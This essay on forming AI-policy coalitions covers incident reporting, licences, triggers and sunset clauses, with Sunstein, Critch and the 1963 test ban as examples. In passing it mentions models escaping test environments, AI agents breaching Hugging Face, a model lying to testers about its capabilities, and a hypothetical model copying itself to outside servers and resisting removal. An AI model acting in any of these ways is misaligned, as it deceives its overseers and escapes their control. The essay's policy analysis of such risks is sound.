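Incident reporting shows how the second approach might work. Suppose a bill required frontier developers to notify a federal office within three days of discovering that a model had escaped a test environment, broken into someone else's system or helped a user towards a serious attack.

Supporters of a pause think developers do not understand what they are building. They would expect the accumulating reports to persuade voters, and perhaps foreign governments, that development has to stop. Supporters of regulation would want the reports so that inspectors can design better tests based on how earlier systems failed, and so that courts can use the record when victims sue.

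Supporters of open release worry about what a few closed companies might hide, and a duty to report accidents would make failures harder to conceal. People who favour acceleration with safeguards could see a benefit for careful developers, who would learn from rivals' accidents without suffering them. A careless company might also lose customers after disclosing an accident, which would help careful companies keep the lead that pays for their monitoring.

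The four camps would agree that people outside a company should hear quickly when its model does something seriously harmful, and the bill's preamble could give only that narrow reason. If the sponsors added a finding that superintelligence threatens human extinction, they would please supporters of a pause but make the bill harder for Decker's readers or Nvidia's lawyers to accept. The finding would not change what any company had to do.

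Each further clause would test the agreement. Supporters of open release would want the reports published, while acceleration supporters would worry that the details could help attackers or Chinese developers. The bill might require published summaries and keep the technical details in the federal office. A clause that halted training after a serious report would attract pause supporters but probably drive away acceleration supporters, so the bill would have to leave open what happens after a report. It would also have to specify who must report an incident when a stranger has downloaded and altered an open-weight model. If the original developer were responsible for every copy, supporters of open release would reasonably see the bill as an attack on them.

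When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, nobody noticed while it was happening. A company cannot report what it has not discovered, so a developer that never looked for incidents would fully comply with a reporting requirement. Supporters of regulation would therefore also want a duty to monitor, which costs money and burdens small developers most. The drafters have to stop adding clauses at some point, and where they stop depends on which camp's support they can do without.

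Sunstein saw a particular advantage in settling only what people must settle. Those on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled their larger beliefs illegitimate. A group that wants superintelligence banned forever and a group that wants no ban at all can both vote for incident reporting, because doing so doesn't stop either from campaigning for its position on the ban.

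Sunstein's theory only partly applies to politics. Judges have to decide the case in front of them, which pushes them to find common ground. A coalition can fail to agree, leaving its members with whatever they expected to happen anyway. Agreement also does not show that a measure is good. He gives the example of a rule that nobody under twenty may work. Everyone could agree on what it means, but it would be neither just nor efficient. All four camps might likewise back a reporting rule that produced thousands of reports with nobody to read them.

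### Whether reasons can wait

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought Sunstein was asking judges to do something impossible, and grouped him with the judge Richard Posner in "a Chicago School of anti-theoretical, no-nonsense jurisprudence". In Dworkin's view, a judge who gives a narrow reason for a decision is claiming that the reason fits the rest of the law. If somebody challenges that claim, the judge has to defend it with a more general principle, and perhaps then with a still more general one. Dworkin called this justificatory ascent. A judge may never need to ascend far, but cannot know that in advance or refuse to ascend when challenged.

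*From Theory to Practice* (Sunstein, 1997), published in the Arizona State Law Journal, responds to Dworkin. The position Sunstein was defending is already clear in the lectures and is less hostile to theory than Dworkin's label suggests. He wanted judges to begin at the lowest level of abstraction that would decide the case and go higher only if they had to. He accepted that critics of a bad analogy or a low-level principle might push judges towards broader claims. But he thought that judges have little time, that a single theory of free speech or property is likely to be too crude for all the values at stake, and that unelected officials should be slow to impose one.

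Sunstein used the United States Sentencing Commission to show what busy people do in practice. Its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set whatever sentences would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. So the members started from the average sentences judges had given and explained particular departures from them. One member, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, said there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". Sunstein conceded that the old sentences might have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the guidelines would then have preserved.

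Dworkin's objection seems weaker against a coalition than against a judge. Each member can publish a complete theory of its own, and only the shared text lacks one. A legislator who votes for incident reporting can likewise give whichever reason persuades the voters at home.

Allies who pass a law without agreeing on its purpose run into trouble when someone has to apply it to a case its drafters did not foresee. Suppose a law requires developers to report incidents, and a model lies to its testers about what it can do, but no one is hurt. The developer should report this if the law is meant to warn of systems that might escape control, but has nothing to report if the law is meant to help victims recover damages. The allies avoided choosing a purpose so that they could pass the bill, and now an official or a judge has to choose one. The allies can reduce the problem by listing reportable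 events in detail and agreeing on who may add to the list, but they cannot eliminate it, especially when the technology changes every few months.

### Near-term and long-term camps

In 2021, the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to their own field, AI policy. They worried about a split between people who studied present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who studied the possible dangers of much more capable systems. The two groups competed for attention, and Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would come to see them as interest groups rather than as a body of experts with a coherent agenda.

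They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nothing is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent need to act on a practical issue that both sides share. People should keep arguing if the disagreement looks resolvable, and they have time to do so if action isn't urgent.

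Stix and Maas proposed four areas for cooperation, with a different motive for each side:

- Norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse. One side worried about criminals and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the eventual open development of very advanced systems.
- Global rules on military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together for years.
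- Protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle both present and future problems badly.
- Protection of citizens from opaque systems that steer their behaviour. People concerned with the present feared manipulation and surveillance. People concerned with the long term feared that some group might use such systems to fix its own values in place for good.

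Their case for cooperation rests partly on history. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists who united against anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology specialists, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Three cases chosen to illustrate an argument cannot establish that unity caused the successes. The biologists at Asilomar were largely setting rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than getting a legislature to regulate other people's work.

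Stix and Maas acknowledged that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because people who have never examined their differences do not know which new question will expose them. With the reporting bill, the first report involving an open-weight model might reveal that some camps had wanted a warning system and others had wanted evidence against a rival remedy.

The agreement is also a stopgap. Two groups that hurry to adopt one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to a better policy. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, is more hopeful, arguing that political philosophers who give up the claim to a complete ideal can use partial agreements to make progress over time. She also raises the problem of second best, which is that correcting one fault while others remain can make matters worse. A reporting duty could do this if nobody audits the companies,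 because the company that searches hardest for incidents will report the most and look the most dangerous.

The third drawback is vagueness. People may think they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed that developers should act responsibly. Stix and Maas called this the worst of both worlds, since the groups stop discussing their differences and still get no policy. They advised people to stay close to concrete, actionable goals, such as a certification scheme with named tests. Many organisations had already issued codes of AI ethics whose similar wording hid disagreements about what the words required.

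The division that worried Stix and Maas was mainly about which dangers deserve attention, while the harder disputes of 2026 are over remedies for the same danger. A rule against AI disinformation can serve both camps they described without harming either, but supporters of acceleration might spend money to defeat a licence that satisfies supporters of a pause.

In 2021, their proposal on publishing research looked like common ground, because both of their camps could see reasons for caution. The same question now divides supporters of open release from nearly everyone else, which shows that groups that agree on a measure despite one dispute can still split over it because of another.

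The disagreement also looks less intractable now, because evidence could change some of the beliefs that separate the four remedies. This is a reason to prefer measures that produce information, such as incident reporting. But that information may also end the coalition sooner. If three years passed with few reported incidents, supporters of a pause would say that companies were hiding them, while their allies would say that the safeguards were working.

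### When a shared word hides the disagreement

The allies Sunstein describes know what they disagree about. People who condemn murder know that others who condemn it take the opposite view on abortion. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described alliances whose members don't know what they disagree about, which he called conflationary alliances. They form around a word for something that everyone agrees is important but understands differently, and they grow as people attach more meanings to the word.

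He got the idea from conversations about consciousness. Between 2008 and 2018 he talked informally with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics whom he met in graduate school. He asked whether they were conscious and how they could tell. When they answered with near-synonyms such as "awareness", he pressed them to describe the process they had in mind in enough detail that someone could, in principle, check for it in another mind. Most conversations lasted one to three hours.

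Critch remembered about thirty answers and sorted them into 17 meanings of "consciousness". Some people meant the mind's ability to examine itself, while others meant pleasure and pain, being awake, or a sense of where one's limbs are. No meaning had more than about three supporters. Nearly all the people he spoke to valued whatever they meant by the word, and more than 80% seemed surprised when he told them about the other answers.

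The study is weak by ordinary standards, as Critch admits. He took few notes, reported the results from memory, and thinks he probably remembered an answer better if more than one person had given it. His method may also have produced some of the variety, because he would not let people stop at a general description. One reader, Matthew Barnett, found it odd that nobody had mentioned the plain feeling of having an experience, which is what many philosophers mean by consciousness. He wondered whether Critch had translated such answers into something more concrete. The study's more useful finding is the surprise, which suggests that people can use a word together for years without noticing that they mean different things by it.

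Critch's second claim has less support. He argues that a lasting conflationary alliance must resist efforts to clarify its central word, whether deliberately or by habit, because clarity would divide it into factions. His evidence consists of short invented dialogues, and he did not follow an actual alliance to see whether a definition broke it up. Another reader found the idea plausible but said this half of the post would not have persuaded someone who didn't already believe it. Long before Critch, the journalist Walter Lippmann made a similar point about political symbols. He argued that broad words let each supporter imagine a different result, and that supporters discover their differences only when their side is in power.

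Several words in the AI debate can cause this kind of confusion. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem". One is getting an AI system to solve problems as its user or designer specified them. Another is making sure AI enhances human agency, and a third is making sure it leads to good outcomes for society in the long run. A company could solve the first and make the third worse, for example by selling obedient systems to a dictator. "Safety" is also ambiguous. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI researcher recalls someone who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

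Two organisations can honestly campaign together for an AI safety bill even if one expects it to protect children who use chatbots and the other expects it to require tests for loss of control. They run into trouble when a drafter asks for a definition or a senator offers to pass only half of the bill. The word "superintelligence" could cause the same problem, since even Sanders has used it in two senses.

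In a later post, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch warned AI researchers that large alliances would encourage them to blur terms such as "technical safety", "security" and "existential safety". He does not think such alliances are always dishonest or that people should refuse to join them. *Conflationary Alliances*, his introduction to the subject, describes a constant tension between making a word clear and keeping people together, and it names overlapping consensus as a strategy that tends to produce such alliances. Kantians and Catholics who all endorse "human dignity" may be relying on the term's ambiguity more than they realise.

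Critch tries to build an alliance on an ambiguous word only when he is willing to say aloud that many people present may mean something different by it and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. People who have heard this are close to Sunstein's position, because they know they disagree and can ask whether a particular measure would suit them anyway. Before a coalition announces that it wants to stop superintelligence, its organisers could ask each group to write down which existing AI systems its definition would cover. Some groups might leave when they saw the answers, but that would do less damage before the announcement than during the vote.

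## How rivals find a measure that each prefers to doing nothing

Allies who know they disagree can search fairly methodically for a measure that suits them all. The organisers list measures, each specific enough for every camp to see what it would get. Each camp then works out its fallback and scores it as zero, giving positive scores to measures it prefers to the fallback and negative scores to those it likes less. The organisers drop every measure with a negative score from a camp whose support they need, and the allies choose among the rest. As with Sunstein's agreements, nobody has to justify a score to the others.

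A camp's fallback is what it expects to happen without a deal, which may differ from the present situation. A camp that expects Congress to pass a strict law next year should compare a proposed measure with that law rather than with current law. Negotiators call the fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

### A worked example

The scores below are invented for illustration.

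| Measure | Pause | Regulation | Open release | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute limit | +10 | +3 | −6 | −8 |
| Licence for frontier models | +4 | +8 | −7 | +1 |
| Incident reports with whistleblower protection | +1 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The compute limit caps the computation a developer may use to train a model. Pause advocates want this most. Supporters of regulation would accept it, though they would rather have inspectors. Acceleration supporters think it would eliminate the careful developers' lead, and open-release advocates dislike the authority needed to enforce it. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that, at a conference panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak then said that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".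 Anyone who fears concentrated power and believes Hodak would give the ban a low score, however dangerous they think AI is.

The regulation camp likes the licence best. Acceleration supporters find it barely acceptable, because careful developers can afford to comply and it may exclude their careless rivals. Open-release advocates like it least of the three options, because a developer that cannot control how people use its published weights may never qualify.

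Only the third measure gets a positive score from all four camps. It combines the reporting duty with a rule that stops developers from punishing employees who warn the government about a danger.

If the allies can win with three camps, the licence is also an option, and both pause and regulation advocates prefer it to incident reports. The organisers therefore have to decide whose support they need before they rule out any measure. But leaving out the open-release camp would give it a strong reason to spend money opposing the bill.

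Adding up scores from different camps is not useful, because nobody knows whether one camp's +4 is worth as much as another's. The sizes do matter within a camp, so pause advocates who score the ban at +10 and the reports at +1 should be equally happy with a guarantee of the reports and a one-in-ten chance of the ban. Real organisations could not score their preferences so exactly, and their members would disagree about the scores, but they can usually say whether they prefer a given draft to nothing, and how strongly.

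Camps may not say truthfully which measures they prefer to doing nothing. A camp that admits it would welcome incident reports has little left to bargain with, so it has a motive to sound indifferent. An organiser can ask each camp in private which single clause would make it walk away. Bluffing is harder on this question because the others may remove the clause the camp names.

### When a fallback changes

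Suppose open-release advocates come to expect a ban on open weights, which would be worth −9 to them. The licence, at −7, is now better than what they expect without a deal, so they have reason to support it even though they dislike it as much as before. They would also prefer the ban on training, at −6, to no deal, but the acceleration camp would still block it.

It makes sense for supporters of open weights to switch to backing a licence for AI developers only if the licence replaces the ban on open weights. If Congress might pass both, they would be helping to enact one restriction while still at risk of the other. They would probably ask for a clause that lets licensed developers publish their weights, or for a public promise from the ban's sponsors to drop it.

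The same news can change other camps' fallbacks. Many acceleration supporters fear that powerful models will spread to careless developers, and some would welcome a ban on open weights. If they valued the ban at +3, they would no longer settle for the licence at +1, so the threat that made one camp willing to negotiate would make them unwilling.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh describes how the United States could help or hinder a deal with China by strengthening its fallback, meaning its position if talks fail. It could do this by gathering computing power into one project or by getting better at sabotaging Chinese data centres. To the extent that one country's gain in the race is the other's loss, China's fallback would get worse and it would have more reason to make a deal. But Americans who felt safer racing would have less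 reason to make one. Marsh thinks such steps might help if Washington wanted an agreement and Beijing was stalling, but could shrink the range of deals that suited both if they were already close to agreeing. He is unsure which case is more likely and calls these policies riskier than the rest of his list.

After the November elections, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy rules but face a president who prefers light ones and can veto their bills. He concluded that this is a good moment for a light law that deals with the main concerns. Supporters of strict rules should expect to get nothing from a vetoed bill, so they gain from a modest one. Their opponents may accept it if they fear a harsher law under a later president. Londono prefers light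 regulation anyway, and a supporter of strict rules could argue instead that another year of AI accidents would make a veto too embarrassing to use.

### What a weak measure does to a stronger one

A score for incident reports covers only what the reports do. Passing a weak measure can also change the odds of a stronger one.

Suppose pause advocates think Congress has a 20% chance of passing the ban later, and that passing the incident-reporting measure now would cut this to 10% because legislators would feel they had dealt with AI. The advocates value the ban at 10, so they lose 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is exactly what they gain from the reports. If the chance fell by more than ten percentage points, they would do better to oppose the measure, even though they like it.

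The opposite can also happen. A series of alarming reports might raise the chance of a ban from 20% to 25%, which would add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the pause advocates' score. It would also lower the acceleration supporters' score by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, from +2 to +1.6.

Pause advocates may back a law requiring incident reports because they think the evidence will lead to a ban, while acceleration supporters may back it because they think a modest law will reduce pressure for stricter rules. This disagreement about the future makes the deal easier to reach. The two forecasts cannot both be right, however, so at least one camp will be disappointed and may then try to repeal or replace the law.

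Some supporters of regulation have their own objection to quick, weak action. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the idea of technical debt from software, where hasty patches make each later feature harder to build. They argue that the American government has built up a similar debt by stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technologies, and they want Congress to set up a new expert agency. Their objection applies well to a bill that sends reports to an office created for something else, because a later Congress would have to untangle that arrangement before it could do more. It does not apply to every weak bill, since a short reporting law written for AI might be a sound first part of the new agency's work.

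### Trades, packages, sunsets and triggers

When no measure on the list suits everyone, the allies can change the terms.

The oldest method is to trade votes across issues. A representative who cares about electricity bills may be indifferent to a bill on AI incident reports, and a colleague who cares about AI may mildly dislike a bill on the energy costs of data centres. If each votes for the other's bill, both get what they care about most. The trade is risky if the votes come months apart, because whoever votes second can break the promise. It can also leave people outside the bargain worse off, and opponents can trade votes too.

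Putting both halves in one bill solves the problem of timing. The bill could contain the licence, which scores −7 with the open-release camp, and a guarantee that developers may always publish the weights of models well below the frontier. If the guarantee is worth +8 to open-release advocates, −2 to pause advocates, −3 to supporters of regulation and 0 to the acceleration camp, the package scores +2 for pause, +5 for regulation, +1 for open release and +1 for acceleration. All four camps then prefer it to the fallback.

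The camps would still argue over whether to choose the package or the incident reports. Pause and regulation advocates each gain one point more from the package, and the other two camps each gain one point more from the reports. Those two camps could refuse the package and wait for the reports, which they know everyone would accept. To prevent this, a camp that prefers the package must be willing to reject the reports. Pause advocates could make that threat most believably, since they gain only +1 from the reports, and perhaps nothing if they think a weak law delays a strong one. A camp that gains little from the easy measure can therefore have more influence over a larger deal than a camp that gains a lot.

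OpenAI proposed its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. One of its three parts is what the company calls "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This appeals to safety advocates because rules from a few states would cover the whole country. Companies would presumably get more uniform rules. Advocates who expected the states to pass stricter laws every year would value the package less than those who expected the states to stop there.

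An expiry date, or sunset clause, can also make a measure more acceptable to a reluctant camp. If the open-release camp expected a licence to last for decades, a five-year limit might raise its score from −7 to −2, and a small concession could then win its support. But a sunset also means the law lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents win if Congress does nothing, which is easy for Congress to do. People who think AI will be far more dangerous in five years might lose the law just when they need it. The drafters could instead let only the details expire, such as the compute limit, and keep the basic duty in force.

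A trigger makes a rule take effect only if a specified event happens. Suppose the reporting bill also imposed the ban on training if independent testers found that a model could copy itself to outside servers and resist removal. Pause advocates might put the chance of that finding at 60%, supporters of regulation at 30%, and the other two camps at 10%. Each camp would then score the bill by multiplying its estimate by its score for the ban and adding its score for the reports.

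| Camp | Reports alone | Chance of the trigger, as this camp sees it | Reports with a triggered ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | +1 | 60% | +7.0 |
| Regulation | +4 | 30% | +4.9 |
| Open release | +2 | 10% | +1.4 |
| Acceleration | +2 | 10% | +1.2 |

All four camps would accept a bill containing a ban that two of them would otherwise fight. The sceptics are conceding a ban that they think will probably never take effect. The arrangement fails if acceleration supporters come to think the trigger has more than a 25% chance of firing, because the expected loss then exceeds their +2. They might also change their view of the ban itself if such a test went badly.

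Triggers create conflict over who decides whether the event has happened. A developer could dispute the test, and a government eager to lead the AI race could pressure the testers. The event has to be something outsiders can observe, so a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" would not work. The drafters also have to name the body that will announce that the event has happened.

### Measures that keep options open

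Some measures make every remedy easier to adopt later without committing anyone to one now. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well. They think transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

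They would start with rules that require companies to share information. Transparency rules make companies publish it, while reporting rules make them give it to a government office in confidence, which suits trade secrets and dangerous details. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Once such rules worked, auditors could check whether companies followed their own safety plans.

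Winter and Bullock also want broader protection for whistleblowers. A California law already shields employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa would cover people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger even if the company has broken no law. This matters because a company could legally release a very dangerous model.

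Winter and Bullock draw their advice on definitions from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on its base model's final training run. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but a fixed dollar limit does go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition. An earlier draft of SB 1047 did something similar, and they think its sponsors probably added the dollar limit to reassure start-ups, the kind of concession that can win over an ally but make a law less effective.

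Other options disappear with time. A treaty that limits training needs a way to check who has how many AI chips, and Marsh expects this to get harder as the world makes more chips and China relies less on foreign suppliers. He wants the United States to start a registry of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip, beginning with what its intelligence agencies can find out. He also wants the government to pay for equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models, so that nobody could train new ones there. If this worked, companies could keep serving customers during a pause. In the example above, acceleration supporters might then score the ban at −4 instead of −8, so the equipment could bring a deal closer without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Open-release advocates may dislike the registry, though a high threshold for registration would spare most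 individuals and small laboratories.

Whether these measures keep options open depends on how they work in practice. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty about which incidents count may be part of the reason. A regulator that never hears of such cases has no more options than before, so pause advocates would be right to lower their +1 for a reporting duty with the same gap.

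Winter and Bullock tell people who want stricter rules to support these measures while campaigning for more. Winter and Bullock themselves consider a treaty against frontier development a bad idea, and in April 2026 they wrote that it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. In a July essay, Bullock (2026) wrote that their approach beats the status quo "under most worldviews". That is true if the weak measure doesn't change the odds of passing a strong one. Someone who thinks it would halve those odds could accept all their claims about information and still oppose the measure.

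Bullock also anticipates a complaint from libertarians, who may see the plan as giving the government a power it will look for reasons to use. He replies that a surge of public anger could bring regulation anyway, and that companies might prefer a competent regulator to an improvised one. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the country's technology regulation, without cause. A reader of Bullock's essay doubted that such an agency could recruit and keep expert staff. Open-release advocates might worry more about the president's control itself, because every later president could use a body that was built to keep options open.

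### Which beliefs can move

The scores come from beliefs, and political scientists have long studied which beliefs people will give up in a bargain. Paul Sabatier began developing the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s and then extended it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. It describes how advocacy coalitions, which are lasting alliances of people with shared beliefs, compete over a field of policy for a decade or more. The four camps would need only a policy coalition, which can end after a single vote.

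The advocacy coalition framework sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern human nature and basic values, such as whether liberty matters more than safety, and people almost never change them. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field and include how serious a problem is, what causes it, and whether governments or markets should handle it. People hold these firmly, though years of evidence or a major shock may change them. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as budget size or whether a company has three days or fifteen to file a report, and people revise them fairly readily. Coalitions should therefore form around shared policy core beliefs and bargain over secondary ones.

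Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier, in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reviewed what six case studies implied for their theory. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, later catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014, on top of 80 in an earlier review. This wide use shows that researchers find the framework convenient, but it doesn't show that its predictions come true. Tests of its claims about how coalitions form have had mixed results, and it is still unclear whether allies must share core beliefs or whether shared secondary beliefs are enough.

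*Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* examined 1,410 statements in the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and USA Today, and linked organisations that took the same positions. It found three coalitions, centred on the economy, ecology and science. They differed over whether humans were changing the climate, whether ecology should come before the economy, and whether government regulation was desirable. Views on specific policies, such as a cap on emissions with tradable permits, did not divide organisations in the same way, and a policy could have supporters in different coalitions.

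This suggests that groups with different outlooks can want the same measure, as the four camps might with incident reports. But the evidence consists of statements to newspapers, and it is easier to say one favours a cap than to support a bill with a particular cap and list of exemptions. Organisations that agree on a measure in the press might still disagree on its clauses.

On AI, beliefs about how fast reporting should be are secondary, and the allies can bargain over them. The question of whether governments do more harm by acting too little or by acting badly is closer to the policy core, and redrafting a bill will not settle it.

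### Two views of the same weak bill

In her November 2026 post, Grace was as relaxed about badly designed rules as about excessive ones. She wrote that badly designed rules would most likely slow AI down by accident, which she put in the same category as over-regulation. Someone who shares her view would accept clumsy definitions in a weak bill and mainly ask whether the bill made stopping dangerous AI more likely.

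The policy analyst Dean Ball judges such bills very differently, though he is alarmed too. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and has since announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he will build a policy team there. He told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that people would lock themselves in to "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world they were trying to avoid.

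Ball's 2025 essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, published on Hyperdimensional before he joined OpenAI, explains why he opposed SB 1047. He argued that regulation is "inherently path dependent" because it writes into law the guesses of particular people at a particular time. He suspected that models would soon pose biological and cyber risks, but was not confident enough about the timing to support the bill. He prefers policies that would be useful however AI develops.

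As a second illustration, suppose that two people both value an incident-reporting bill at +2 and see a 25% chance that officials will gradually turn it into a clumsy licensing system. The first shares Ball's fear and scores that system at −8, so the expected loss of 2 brings the bill's value to zero. The second shares Grace's view and scores the system at +4 because it would slow AI down, which raises the bill's value to +3. The first would ask for a sunset clause and tight limits on the agency, while the second would think both made a weak bill weaker.

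Ball has good evidence that officials can stretch a mild measure. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that an executive order of June 2026, which set up supposedly voluntary tests of frontier models, had become compulsory licensing in practice. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Someone who shares Grace's view could answer that two powerful models reached fewer people as a result, which is roughly what she would want.

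Her argument is weaker when a bad rule does something other than slow AI. A licence could keep small developers out and leave the leaders free to race. A rule based on training costs could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, while legislators believed they had solved the problem. Such rules would leave AI under-regulated, which she would have her own reasons to fear. People who, like wolajacy, doubt that AI could recover from a halt also reject her premise that an accidental slowdown does little harm. If investors are easily scared off, even a clumsy rule might do lasting damage.

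Ball's caution also carries a risk. A reader of his 2025 essay pointed out that waiting can lock people in too. Ball expected AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so by the time anyone knew which law was wise, Congress might no longer be able to pass it.

During the argument over SB 1047, Ball said publicly that he would reconsider his opposition if models learned to reflect on their answers, catch their mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI's o1 model did so soon afterwards, and a year later he supported SB 53, the bill that followed. Organisers could ask other sceptics, before drafting starts, what evidence would change their score, and then write the bill so that the rule tightens when that evidence appears.

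## Nuclear arms control: partial bans and the freeze campaign

Campaigners against nuclear weapons faced real versions of these bargains during the Cold War. Nearly all thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they wanted different remedies. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the remedies to beliefs about why wars start. People who blamed the arms industry and the culture around it wanted disarmament. People who blamed weapons that reward striking first wanted treaties to restrict them. People who blamed aggressive states wanted treaties that kept peaceful states militarily ahead. The agreements that succeeded served more than one of these aims.

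### The partial test ban of 1963

Before 1963 the nuclear powers tested most of their bombs in the open air. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. By 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in American wheat and milk. By then Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Its first newspaper advertisement said that ending the tests would stop the contamination and give the world "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control" (Wittner, *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*). Parents who worried about milk and people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could both support ending the tests.

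The leaders had other reasons. John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and particularly wanted to stop China from getting them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to continue testing everywhere because they thought the United States could not otherwise keep its lead.

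Negotiators spent years on a comprehensive ban, which would have covered underground tests too, and failed mainly over inspection. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to suspicious sites. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, new American data suggested that they had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that the work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

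The two sides came within a few inspections a year of each other. American officials first asked for 20, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. According to Wittner, Khrushchev had understood that the Americans would accept two to four, had persuaded his colleagues to agree, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. But the disagreement was probably about more than the number. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. In July 1963 he ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice but not the bacon.

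A ban on tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space avoided the inspection problem, because each country could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) records the Joint Chiefs' view that a ban which permitted underground tests no longer required on-site inspection. The Americans had proposed much the same thing in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. By 1963 he had more to lose by refusing, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war and his quarrel with China was getting bitter. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted it partly to isolate the Chinese.

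Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from August 1963, sets out their conditions:

- The Soviet Union should have no important advantage in weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating should not seriously change the military balance.
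- Withdrawal should be simple.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it had to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

The Chiefs decided that the treaty did not meet the first criterion, since the United States would not be able to catch up in very large bombs. But they thought it might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they judged that these possible gains outweighed the loss.

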